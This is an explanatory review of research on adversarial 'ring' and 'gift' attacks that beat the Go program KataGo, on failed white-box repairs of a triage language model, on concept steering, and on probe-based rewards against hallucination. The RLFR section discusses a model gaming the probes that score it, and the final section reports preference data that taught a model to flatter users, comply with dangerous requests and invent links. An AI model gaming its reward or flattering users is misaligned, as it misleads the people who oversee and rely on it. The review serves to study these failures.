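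The repairs made some attacks harder. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December attacker's method against the December version of KataGo with 512 visits, but only three to copy the larger ring against the same version with 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw that does not involve rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to set up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that move illegal. The attacker's trapped group therefore survives, and KataGo usually loses.

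This gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits and used 6 percent of KataGo's training compute. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. The attack may work because superko rarely changes the result of a game, so self-play gave the network little training signal about when it matters.

Extra search is a better defence against the gift attack than against rings. The attack works only if the gift looks attractive to KataGo and KataGo doesn't examine what follows, and its win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. After the developers added positions from this attack to the training data, the same attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version. However, Tseng and colleagues' new attacker against that version used rings, so their only evidence that the gift flaw is gone is the old attacker's failure.

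### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If retraining against one attacker leaves a program vulnerable to other attacks, a developer might repeat the process until none remain. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker to beat it.

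KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained on. With enough search, it also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, beat the final version in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The attacker used 26 percent as much compute as the defender, with the compute for earlier attackers included in both totals.

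Because an outsider would not have had the intermediate versions to practise on, the researchers trained two more attackers directly against the final version. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, using 5 percent of the defender's compute, and the other won 91 percent, using 9 percent. At 4,096 visits they won only 4 and 5 percent, so the nine rounds provided some protection when KataGo searched more. As a side effect of the repair, the repaired network lost 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits to the undefended June 2022 network.

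All the attackers still used rings. Some built a large group inside the ring and others a tiny one, and two relied on kos, local fights in which players take turns capturing a single stone. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each defense separately.

The compute needed for each step helps explain why this is hard to finish. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a particular attack takes little compute, but finding enough different attacks to train on takes far more. Attacks look less demanding when the compute for one attacker is compared with the compute for KataGo's whole training history. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce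 a full defence, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, the kind used by KataGo and the other programs known to lose to rings. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, explains that a convolutional network may struggle with a pattern larger than its local view, whereas a vision transformer takes in the whole board at once.

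Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The rate is low, but this attacker loses to amateurs and had never played against a transformer.

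After training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The attacker's total compute, including what it inherited from the original, was 467 percent of the transformer's, partly because the transformer had much less training than KataGo.

A simpler test shows that the ring itself is the problem. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning but White has a ring. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7 percent, which is about right. The board is so small that distance is unlikely to explain the error, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

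### Adaptive tests

The repairs looked successful until someone ran an adaptive test by training a new attacker. In a game, such a test looks for the worst result that any attacker can achieve within a given budget. If $W(a, v)$ is the win rate of attacker $a$ against program $v$, the quantity of interest is

$$W^*(v) = \max_{a \in A} W(a, v)$$

where $A$ is the set of attackers that someone could train with the available compute and access. Nobody can train them all, so the best attacker found gives only a lower bound on $W^*$.

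The final network from the nine rounds shows how loose this bound can be. At 4,096 visits, the ninth attacker won 59 percent of games against it, while the two attackers trained directly against it won only 4 and 5 percent. Testing with only those two might have made the network look nearly safe at that setting. An adaptive test can therefore prove that a flaw remains, but not that it is gone. The result depends on the search's compute and starting point, and training progress is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

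An adaptive test is stricter than a held-out benchmark, whose examples do not depend on how the repaired model behaves. But it also needs a standard for what counts as the same flaw, since every complex program will lose to some opponent. Tseng and colleagues consider, among other standards, whether a person of ordinary skill could take over at the critical moment and consistently do much better. All the defended programs failed this standard, because an amateur could stop the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring or other exposed stones, and the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

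### Possible causes

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a forum discussion. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network could pass a count of liberties from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring the count can keep going round and include the same liberties several times.

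Suppose four stones have 1, 0, 2 and 0 liberties. If they form a line, the count passed along it goes 1, 1, 3, 3 and stops at the correct total. If the last stone is connected back to the first, the count continues from 3, reaching 6 after the second lap and 9 after the third. Real rings are longer, but the same error makes a ring with few liberties look safe. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector, describes a similar error in counting eyes.

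Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Three independently trained programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, also badly misjudged the ring positions he tried on them. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games, so self-play does little to train a network to learn a more complicated count. He was more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation but allowed that the details might be wrong.

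Nobody seems to have confirmed the counting mechanism inside the network. A participant in the same discussion reported that an interpretability group had studied a related problem about counting liberties but "didn't get very far". Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on positions that differed by one stone, with and without a ring. The activations began to differ clearly at layer 26, in only a few channels (the separate maps of numbers that a layer computes over the board). Training on rings changed the same channels in a similar way. These results narrow down where to look, but they don't show what the channels compute or whether they cause the mistake.

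The transformer experiment tested part of Wu's explanation. Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would have the same weakness, and the result shows that the weakness does not require convolution. A transformer might still learn the same faulty count, so the experiment does not rule out the counting mechanism. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never explore such positions. They reached this view mostly by elimination, and they also leave open the possibility of a more general weakness in deep learning.

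Another participant in the discussion suggested that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this while learning to avoid them in another. The nine rounds are evidence against this explanation for the failed repairs, because the final network could still beat the earlier attackers. But its training data included games from every earlier round, and a network trained only on recent games might forget more.

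The variety of rings is a better explanation for why the repairs did not generalise. Wu remarked that there are many distinct tactical cases and some seemed harder to learn than others. A ring may be large or small, may or may not have an eye, and may be in a race with groups inside it, outside it or both. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. These features combine in so many ways that a few thousand starting positions can leave most cases uncovered. An attacker needs to find only one uncovered case, so each new attack reveals only a small part of the flaw.

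### The move to transformers

According to the KataGo project's training site, a release in July 2026, after these experiments, added transformer networks that are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, and the project began switching self-play to them in August. The site's announcements include no results for rings. The transformer that lost to the cyclic attack was a much weaker player, so its loss does not show how the new networks would do against it.

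*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examines a hybrid of the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on positions from the original cyclic attack, but still vulnerable. Greater playing strength alone is not a reason to expect the flaw to disappear, because in their own experiments, both the transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger.

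## A language model that misses medical emergencies

Nobody has located the cause of KataGo's misjudgement inside its network, and the attempts to repair it relied on more training or a new design. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that often failed to flag patients who needed urgent attention. They seemed to have a better starting point, because a probe could identify nearly all of these patients from the model's activations. They tried four white-box methods of correcting the model's answers, and the best one corrected about a quarter of the missed cases.

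The task was triage, or sorting urgent cases from routine ones. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 short cases, and 132 of those 200 contained a hazard. There were 18 kinds of hazard, including anaphylaxis, drug interactions, privacy problems and patients not taking their prescriptions. The other 200 cases were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard. Three doctors labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

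Basu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, and Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built around readable concepts. Each model read a case and wrote a free-text answer on whether the case contained a hazard that needed action. A program counted the hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

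Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45 percent, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Steerling detected 51 hazards (35 percent) and raised 78 false alarms (30 percent), so it flagged hazardous cases only slightly more often than benign ones.

The probe was a logistic regression on Qwen's activations, averaged over all input tokens. At layer 23, it reached an AUC of 0.982 on cases it was not trained on. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity from this figure and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. But sensitivity depends heavily on the threshold for raising an alarm, which has no effect on AUC, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly and Qwen answered 281 correctly, a gap of about 26 points.

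### Four attempts to correct the answers

The first method changed concepts in Steerling, using only the hazards the doctor had written. For each case, the researchers compared detected and missed hazards from other cases, usually of the same kind, and chose the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most. They fixed those strengths at values between 0 and 1. The best setting was 0, which switches the concepts off. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.

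The random control's result is odd, because the average concept had a strength of only 0.0001 and setting it to zero should change almost nothing. Yet 55 of the 132 answers changed from detected to missed or the reverse. The model's answers probably varied from run to run because the researchers used a setting that picks each word partly at random. Steerling originally detected 36 percent of these hazards. If a second run also detected 36 percent, regardless of which ones the first run detected, it would "correct" 36 percent of the misses and "lose" 64 percent of the detections. The random control's figures were close to these, at 31 and 62 percent. Running the unmodified model twice would have shown how much of the change was noise, but the paper reports no such test.

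For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 differed significantly between hazardous and benign cases. While Qwen wrote its answer, the researchers clamped the top 20, holding each at its average strength in detected hazards or at twice that. This corrected no missed hazards and lost no detections. Clamping random features had no effect either.

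Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. This is possible, but a complete absence of effect is surprising because their procedure replaced the layer's activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally disturb a model at least a little. A programming error that stopped the edit from reaching the model would give the same result. Comparing later activations with and without the edit could distinguish the two explanations.

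For the third method, the researchers first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to see which words rank highest there. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked below ten thousandth on average, even at the last layer. This is weak evidence about how Qwen handles hazards, because the researchers looked only at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The difference in ranks between detected and missed hazards was clearest at layer 22, so the researchers edited the activations there.

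They call this edit activation patching, a name that usually means copying an activation from one run into another, as causal tracing does. Here they added a steering vector, as they also did at layer 23 for the fourth method. The vector points from the average activation for missed hazards, $\bar h_{\text{miss}}$, to the average for detected ones, $\bar h_{\text{det}}$:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{det}} - \bar h_{\text{miss}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{det}} - \bar h_{\text{miss}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

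Here $h$ is the activation at the last token, $h'$ is the edited activation and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose the two averages are $(5, 6)$ for detected hazards and $(2, 2)$ for missed ones. Dividing their difference, $(3, 4)$, by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so a strength of 10 adds $(6, 8)$ to every activation. How large this change is depends on the usual size of the activations. Basu and colleagues call a strength of 1 standard, but the number has no special meaning.

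| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control (corrected / lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 / 29 |
| Autoencoder features clamped (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 / 7 |
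| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

The vector at layer 23 gave the best result at strength 10, the highest strength tested. It raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to $65 + 19 - 4 = 80$, and sensitivity from 45.1 to 55.6 percent, leaving 64 hazards undetected. The researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random control at this strength. At strength 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the improvement probably depends on the direction. The vector's net gain grew from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10. A higher strength might correct more cases or make the text incoherent.

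The paper does not report how steering affected benign cases. A vector that makes Qwen recommend urgent care more often could also do so for patients who don't need it. Qwen had handled 216 benign cases correctly. If steering changed its answers on these at the same rate as on the hazards it had missed, it would add about 52 false alarms while catching 15 more hazards. The paper also describes no separate test cases for the vector. The researchers computed it from the same 144 hazards they used to measure the corrections, so it might do worse on new patients.

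### Answers scored by keywords

The number of missed hazards is doubtful. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a care coordinator had shared the message, so an answer might sensibly advise the coordinator to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The scoring program's keyword list included "call your doctor" but not this phrase, so the program counted such answers as misses. With a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 percent (105 of 144 hazards), which means that about half of the errors the researchers had tried to correct were scoring errors.

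Basu and colleagues reply that the problem affects steered and unsteered answers equally, so it does not bias their estimates of the effect. They overlook that they also used the original keywords to make the vector, by sorting hazards into detected and missed. The vector may therefore partly represent the difference between addressing the patient and addressing the coordinator. Some of the 19 corrections may be changes in phrasing, and some answers counted as uncorrected may have been right already.

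Even with the refined list, Qwen missed 39 hazards. These are a better target for repair, but the paper does not report how many of them any method corrected.

### What a probe's success means

The probe's high score also needs checking, because 66 percent of the cases the doctor wrote were hazards, compared with 6 percent of the real messages. A probe that could only tell the doctor's cases from the real messages would be right 80 percent of the time and have an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe must have done more than this. It made 15 mistakes in all, so it classified at least 185 of the doctor's 200 cases correctly, whereas labelling them all hazards would have got only 132 right.

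But Qwen's processing may have contributed little to the probe's performance. The probe already had an AUC of 0.96 on the first layer's activations, and the remaining 27 layers added less than 0.02. Because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole input, the probe could have relied largely on which words the input contained. One doctor wrote all 200 invented cases, so the hazards may differ from the benign cases in wording that other doctors or patients would not use.

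Even a probe that works on any source would not show that Qwen uses the information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling, cites experiments in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings. A probe learns from labelled cases, so some of its accuracy can come from that training rather than from the model. Qwen received no such labels and had to guess which situations the doctors would count as hazards.

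Basu and colleagues did not remove the probe's direction or steer along it, so they did not test whether Qwen uses the information. Their vector separates detected hazards from missed ones, and it lies about 60 degrees from the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases. They did choose which autoencoder features to clamp by comparing hazardous and benign cases, but clamping them had no effect.

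Other ways of measuring the gap give much smaller figures. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examines newer models' decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, a model's written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. This count does not depend on a trained classifier, but it cannot replace a probe because it misses information that never appears in the text. Some of the models with the smallest gaps committed to an action more readily and often chose the wrong one, so a smaller gap does not necessarily indicate a better model.

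### How far the negative result extends

The autoencoder experiment is the weakest support for the claim in the paper's title that these methods cannot correct errors. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each feature, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, far too many for the autoencoder to be readable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used public autoencoders with about ten active features per token and found that less sparse versions steered almost as well. The lack of sparsity may therefore matter less than the small training set. But the less sparse versions were also ready-made public autoencoders, so the result is little evidence about one trained on so little text.

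Removing features repaired the profession classifier, in which a logistic regression predicted the profession directly from the edited activations. Repairing triage is harder because the edit has to influence a whole written answer. The negative result may be right for that reason, but a test with one faulty or poorly trained autoencoder is not enough to establish it.

The steering vector result is better evidence of a limit. A simple edit at one layer produced a modest gain at best, with an unknown number of extra false alarms. This is a good reason not to rely on such edits in a hospital, but it does not show that all white-box methods fail. The study covers one task and two fairly small models, only one of which showed much ability to do the task. Basu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and recommend trying edits at several layers. They also suggest changing the weights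 through further training, for which a probe can provide the signal.

They also suggest leaving the answers alone and using the probe as a monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This requires only that the activations contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. The probe's results support this use better than they support the claim that Qwen "knows" about the hazards, though someone would first have to test the probe on messages from other clinics.

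### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs makes a much more optimistic claim about correcting Steerling. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), published in the same month as the triage study, describes a repair in which a person finds the readable concepts that drove a harmful output, then suppresses them while the model runs. One example is a prompt that leads Steerling to write instructions for explosive devices.

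Steerling is a concept-bottleneck model, which means that its predictions pass through a layer of concepts that people can inspect and change. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out as blanks, and the model fills them in, beginning with the position where it is most confident. The layers before the bottleneck are those of an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the transformer's activation as a sum:

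$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that the concepts don't reproduce. The model scores a possible next word $y$ by multiplying the whole sum by the word's vector, $W_y$, so concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i\,K_i^\top W_y$ to the score. If $k_i = 0.5$ and $K_i^\top W_y = 4$, the concept adds 2 to the word's score, and setting $k_i$ to zero removes that 2.

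Guide Labs trained the concepts together with the model, whereas researchers fit an SAE to a model that is already trained. The company first had another language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts and used these to label the training text. Roughly another 100,000 concepts have no names. Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 percent for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

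The formula shows exactly how a concept affects the next word, but not why the transformer gave that concept its strength. Guide Labs says it does not claim the whole model is understandable. If Steerling fails to recognise an emergency, a person can see that the relevant concepts are weak, but the reason is in layers as opaque as Qwen's.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Basu and colleagues explain their failure by saying that Steerling's concepts contribute almost nothing to its activations, citing the fact that 99.92 percent of concept strengths were below 0.01. But with 33,732 named concepts, an average case still has about 27 above this level. Guide Labs designed the final model to use only the 32 strongest named concepts at a time, so most strengths should be close to zero. The report estimates that concepts account for about 88 percent of the size of the contributions to a word's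 score, but this includes the unnamed concepts, which a person cannot read and which the triage experiment left unchanged. Neither percentage measures how much the named concepts matter in triage.

The two teams also steered the model differently. Basu and colleagues replaced the strengths $k_i$ in the concept module, after the transformer had finished its work on the current words. Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the activations at many layers:

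$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}, \qquad l \ge L$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, $c$ is the chosen concept, $\gamma$ is the strength and $L$ is the first layer that receives the addition. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector, except that the direction is taken from the model's weights rather than estimated from examples. Later layers process the change, so it can affect more of the model's computation than a replacement at the end.

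The layers did not respond reliably after the initial training. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. Guide Labs then trained the model further while adding directions, rewarding it for activating the corresponding concept and producing related words. Its announcement of the February release, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives 1.35 trillion training tokens, which matches the total after this step. Basu and colleagues therefore probably used a version trained to be steered, but not for the kind of edit they made.

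Steerling was also a poor choice for testing whether a repair can recover correct medical judgements. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes it as a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Its concepts come from general web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, although the triage paper calls them medical. Its detections were only slightly more frequent than its false alarms, so there was little sound judgement for any concept edit to recover.

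Guide Labs' tests measure whether a text expresses a chosen topic, so they do not show whether concept steering can improve triage. A model can write about emergencies without being able to recognize which patient is having one. Suppressing instructions for explosives is closer to changing a topic than to correcting a judgement, so concept steering could suppress harmful text, as Guide Labs claims, even if it is useless for triage.

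### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Even where white-box steering works, a written instruction may work better. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a language model include a given concept in its answers. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the original instruction ($r$) and for including the concept ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

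$$S = \frac{3}{1/f + 1/r + 1/c}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer that gets 0 on any measure scores 0, so a method cannot do well by forcing in the concept and ruining the text. Prompting did best on this test, ahead of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the autoencoders did badly partly because their features had poor labels. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original comparison used one strength for all. On Gemma-2-9B, some of these features steered about as well as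 LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better.

This result makes labelling a likely cause of the earlier failure. But the comparison with LoRA favours feature steering, because the team selected concepts for which it had found good features and took the LoRA score from a test on other concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

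Steerling's results are similar. Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts and had a language model give each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for expressing the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
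| Steering after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but produces worse text. After the extra training, steering's combined score nearly equals the prompting score. However, Guide Labs measured the prompting score on the earlier version, and the later version might also respond better to prompts. These results show no overall advantage for steering over prompting, even in a model designed for steering.

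Instructions may help with triage too. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) finds that much of one deployed triage tool's unsafe behaviour arose because nobody had specified how to weigh a missed emergency against a false alarm. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the tool should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an emergency is above 10 percent. Stating such priorities in plain language moved capable models' answers in the intended direction. Basu and colleagues tried a cautionary instruction on Steerling, the model without instruction training, but report no such test on Qwen. A sentence in the prompt might have corrected more of Qwen's missed hazards than the steering vector did.

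## Training against hallucination with signals read from activations

Basu and colleagues suggested using a probe to guide further training instead of editing activations while the model runs. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on hallucination, a language model's tendency to state things confidently without support. They all work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and they call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

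The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights and 48 layers. It answered about 20,000 questions from LongFact++, a public set covering biography, medicine, law and other fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, extracted about 65 factual claims from each answer and checked each claim twice. About 15 claims per answer had no support. The researchers had asked for detailed, specific answers, so this rate is probably higher than in everyday use.

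Nobody knows why Gemma makes these errors. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, offers some guesses. The model may make up an answer to a factual question as it would make up a story, or earlier training may have rewarded it for sounding fluent and confident. The parts of the network that check facts may also be poorly connected to the output. RLFR doesn't depend on any of these guesses being right.

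### From probes to rewards

RLFR uses four probes, all trained on activations from the original Gemma. One reads layer 20 to mark which tokens belong to a factual claim. Another reads layers 20 and 30 to estimate the probability that the claim is false. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data with claims already marked.

If the estimated probability is at least 0.7, the system shows Gemma the suspicious claim in a separate prompt. Gemma must choose to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and write a short continuation that does so. The other two probes grade the result. One reads layer 20 and estimates whether a correction fixed the error. The other reads layers 20 and 30 and estimates whether a retraction withdrew the right claim.

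To train the grading probes, the researchers had Gemini grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions by the original model. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right claim. Gemma had also maintained 39 percent of the false claims.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here, Gemma writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. If $p_c$ is the probe's estimate that a correction succeeded and $p_r$ is the estimate for a retraction, the rewards are

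$$R_c = \mathrm{clip}(p_c), \qquad R_r = 0.65 \times \mathrm{clip}(p_r - \lambda)$$

where clip limits a number to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions earn less because they are easier, and a model could otherwise learn to retract everything. The researchers wanted 40 percent retractions, so after each step they changed $\lambda$ by $0.2(\hat r - 0.4)$, where $\hat r$ is the actual share. If 60 percent of responses are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a retraction that its probe rates at 0.9 earns $0.65 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, less than a correction rated at 0.6.

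A copy of the original Gemma also reads each response. Illegible or overlong text gets a penalty of 0.2, and vague responses get zero. Corrections that replace a specific claim with a less specific one can receive at most 0.65.

A model can increase such a reward by correcting its errors better or by misleading the probes. To make misleading them harder, Prasad and colleagues run the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original model while it reads the new responses. The model in training cannot improve its score by rearranging its own activations, because the probes do not read them. Training also passes no gradient through the probes, so it does not directly reveal which small changes in activation would fool them. A penalty also discourages large changes in the model's choice of words.

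The model could still learn to use phrases that make the frozen copy's probes score a bad correction too highly, so the researchers had Gemini check the final responses with web search.

### Results and side effects

The researchers tested the trained model on 999 held-out questions in three runs. For the main result, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the grading probes picked the best one.

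| Set-up | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| Same, after counting the effect of the corrections | 7.4 |

The last row subtracts about 3.1 false claims that the model fixed or retracted, and adds about 0.9 true claims that it wrongly challenged. The total reduction is 58 percent, most of which requires running the probes whenever someone uses the model. Without them, the trained model makes 10 percent fewer false claims while making about as many claims as before. This improvement is interesting because training rewarded only the model's responses to flagged claims, not its original answers.

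The drop from 15.8 to 9.6 occurs because inserted corrections affect what the model writes next. The model may avoid building on an earlier error, or write more cautiously in general. Some of this benefit requires no training, since the original Gemma already has 31 percent fewer errors with the same probes and inserted corrections.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded responses did less well. It reduced errors by 39 percent with inserted corrections, but did not change the number of false claims in uninterrupted answers. The researchers evaluated only one fine-tuning run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rewards helped.

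They also had Gemma rate its own responses in words, on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. The response chosen by probe score successfully corrected or retracted the claim in 34 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the response chosen by Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more. Unlike Gemma's ratings, the probes drew on 660,000 graded examples, so their success does not prove that Gemma already distinguished good responses from bad ones.

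The method's main selling point is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064. The first figure excludes the cost of labelling data for the probes. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 responses would have cost about $23,000. The saving is still large, and developers could reuse the probes in later runs.

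The training had side effects. When the system wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by the claim in 37 percent of cases, but the trained model almost never did. Its training had rewarded only corrections and retractions. In one example, the trained model correctly questioned invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, then suggested that this real US Supreme Court case did not exist. In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text, and the model kept retracting what it had just written.

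Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point or less. On the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent.

The system also missed 44 percent of the false claims. The 58 percent figure depends on Gemini's grading, and Gemini also supplied the training labels, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the test revealing it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. The standard for a fix was also fairly loose. In one answer about cardiac arrest, Gemini accepted a general statement about blood loss as a replacement for an invented road accident.

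### Choosing what preference data teaches

RLFR requires researchers to pick a flaw and train probes for it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire team (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looked for unwanted lessons in the training data before a model learned them. They studied preference data, which pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. They used a public dataset called Dolci and DPO, a common training method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

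A preferred answer may be more accurate, but it may also have more emojis, and the label doesn't specify which of these made it better. In theory, the best trained model $\pi^*$ changes the probabilities of the starting model $\pi_0$ according to the reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and emojis contribute 0.7 to the reward. Since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$, training then roughly doubles the odds of an answer with emojis against an equally good one without them. Subtracting 0.7 from the reward of answers with emojis removes this effect, and subtracting 1.4 roughly halves the odds instead.

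To find such concepts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and grouped its features. They also grouped the pairs of answers by topic. For each pair $i$, they calculated how much more often a group of features appeared in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, $u_i$. They then compared a topic $B$ with the rest of the data:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

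Suppose refusal features have an average $u$ of $-0.3$ for dangerous requests and $0.1$ elsewhere. Then $\Delta = -0.4$, which suggests that the data discourage refusals where a developer would want them. Comparing with the rest of the data matters because preferred answers may be longer and contain more features of every kind.

Across groups of features, the predicted changes accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes after DPO. Predictions from a second search, which looked for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 percent. The searches showed that Dolci taught models to comply with some dangerous requests, flatter users who proposed speculative physics, and add web links to answers on sensitive subjects. Nearly all these links were invented, so part of the preference data taught a form of hallucination.

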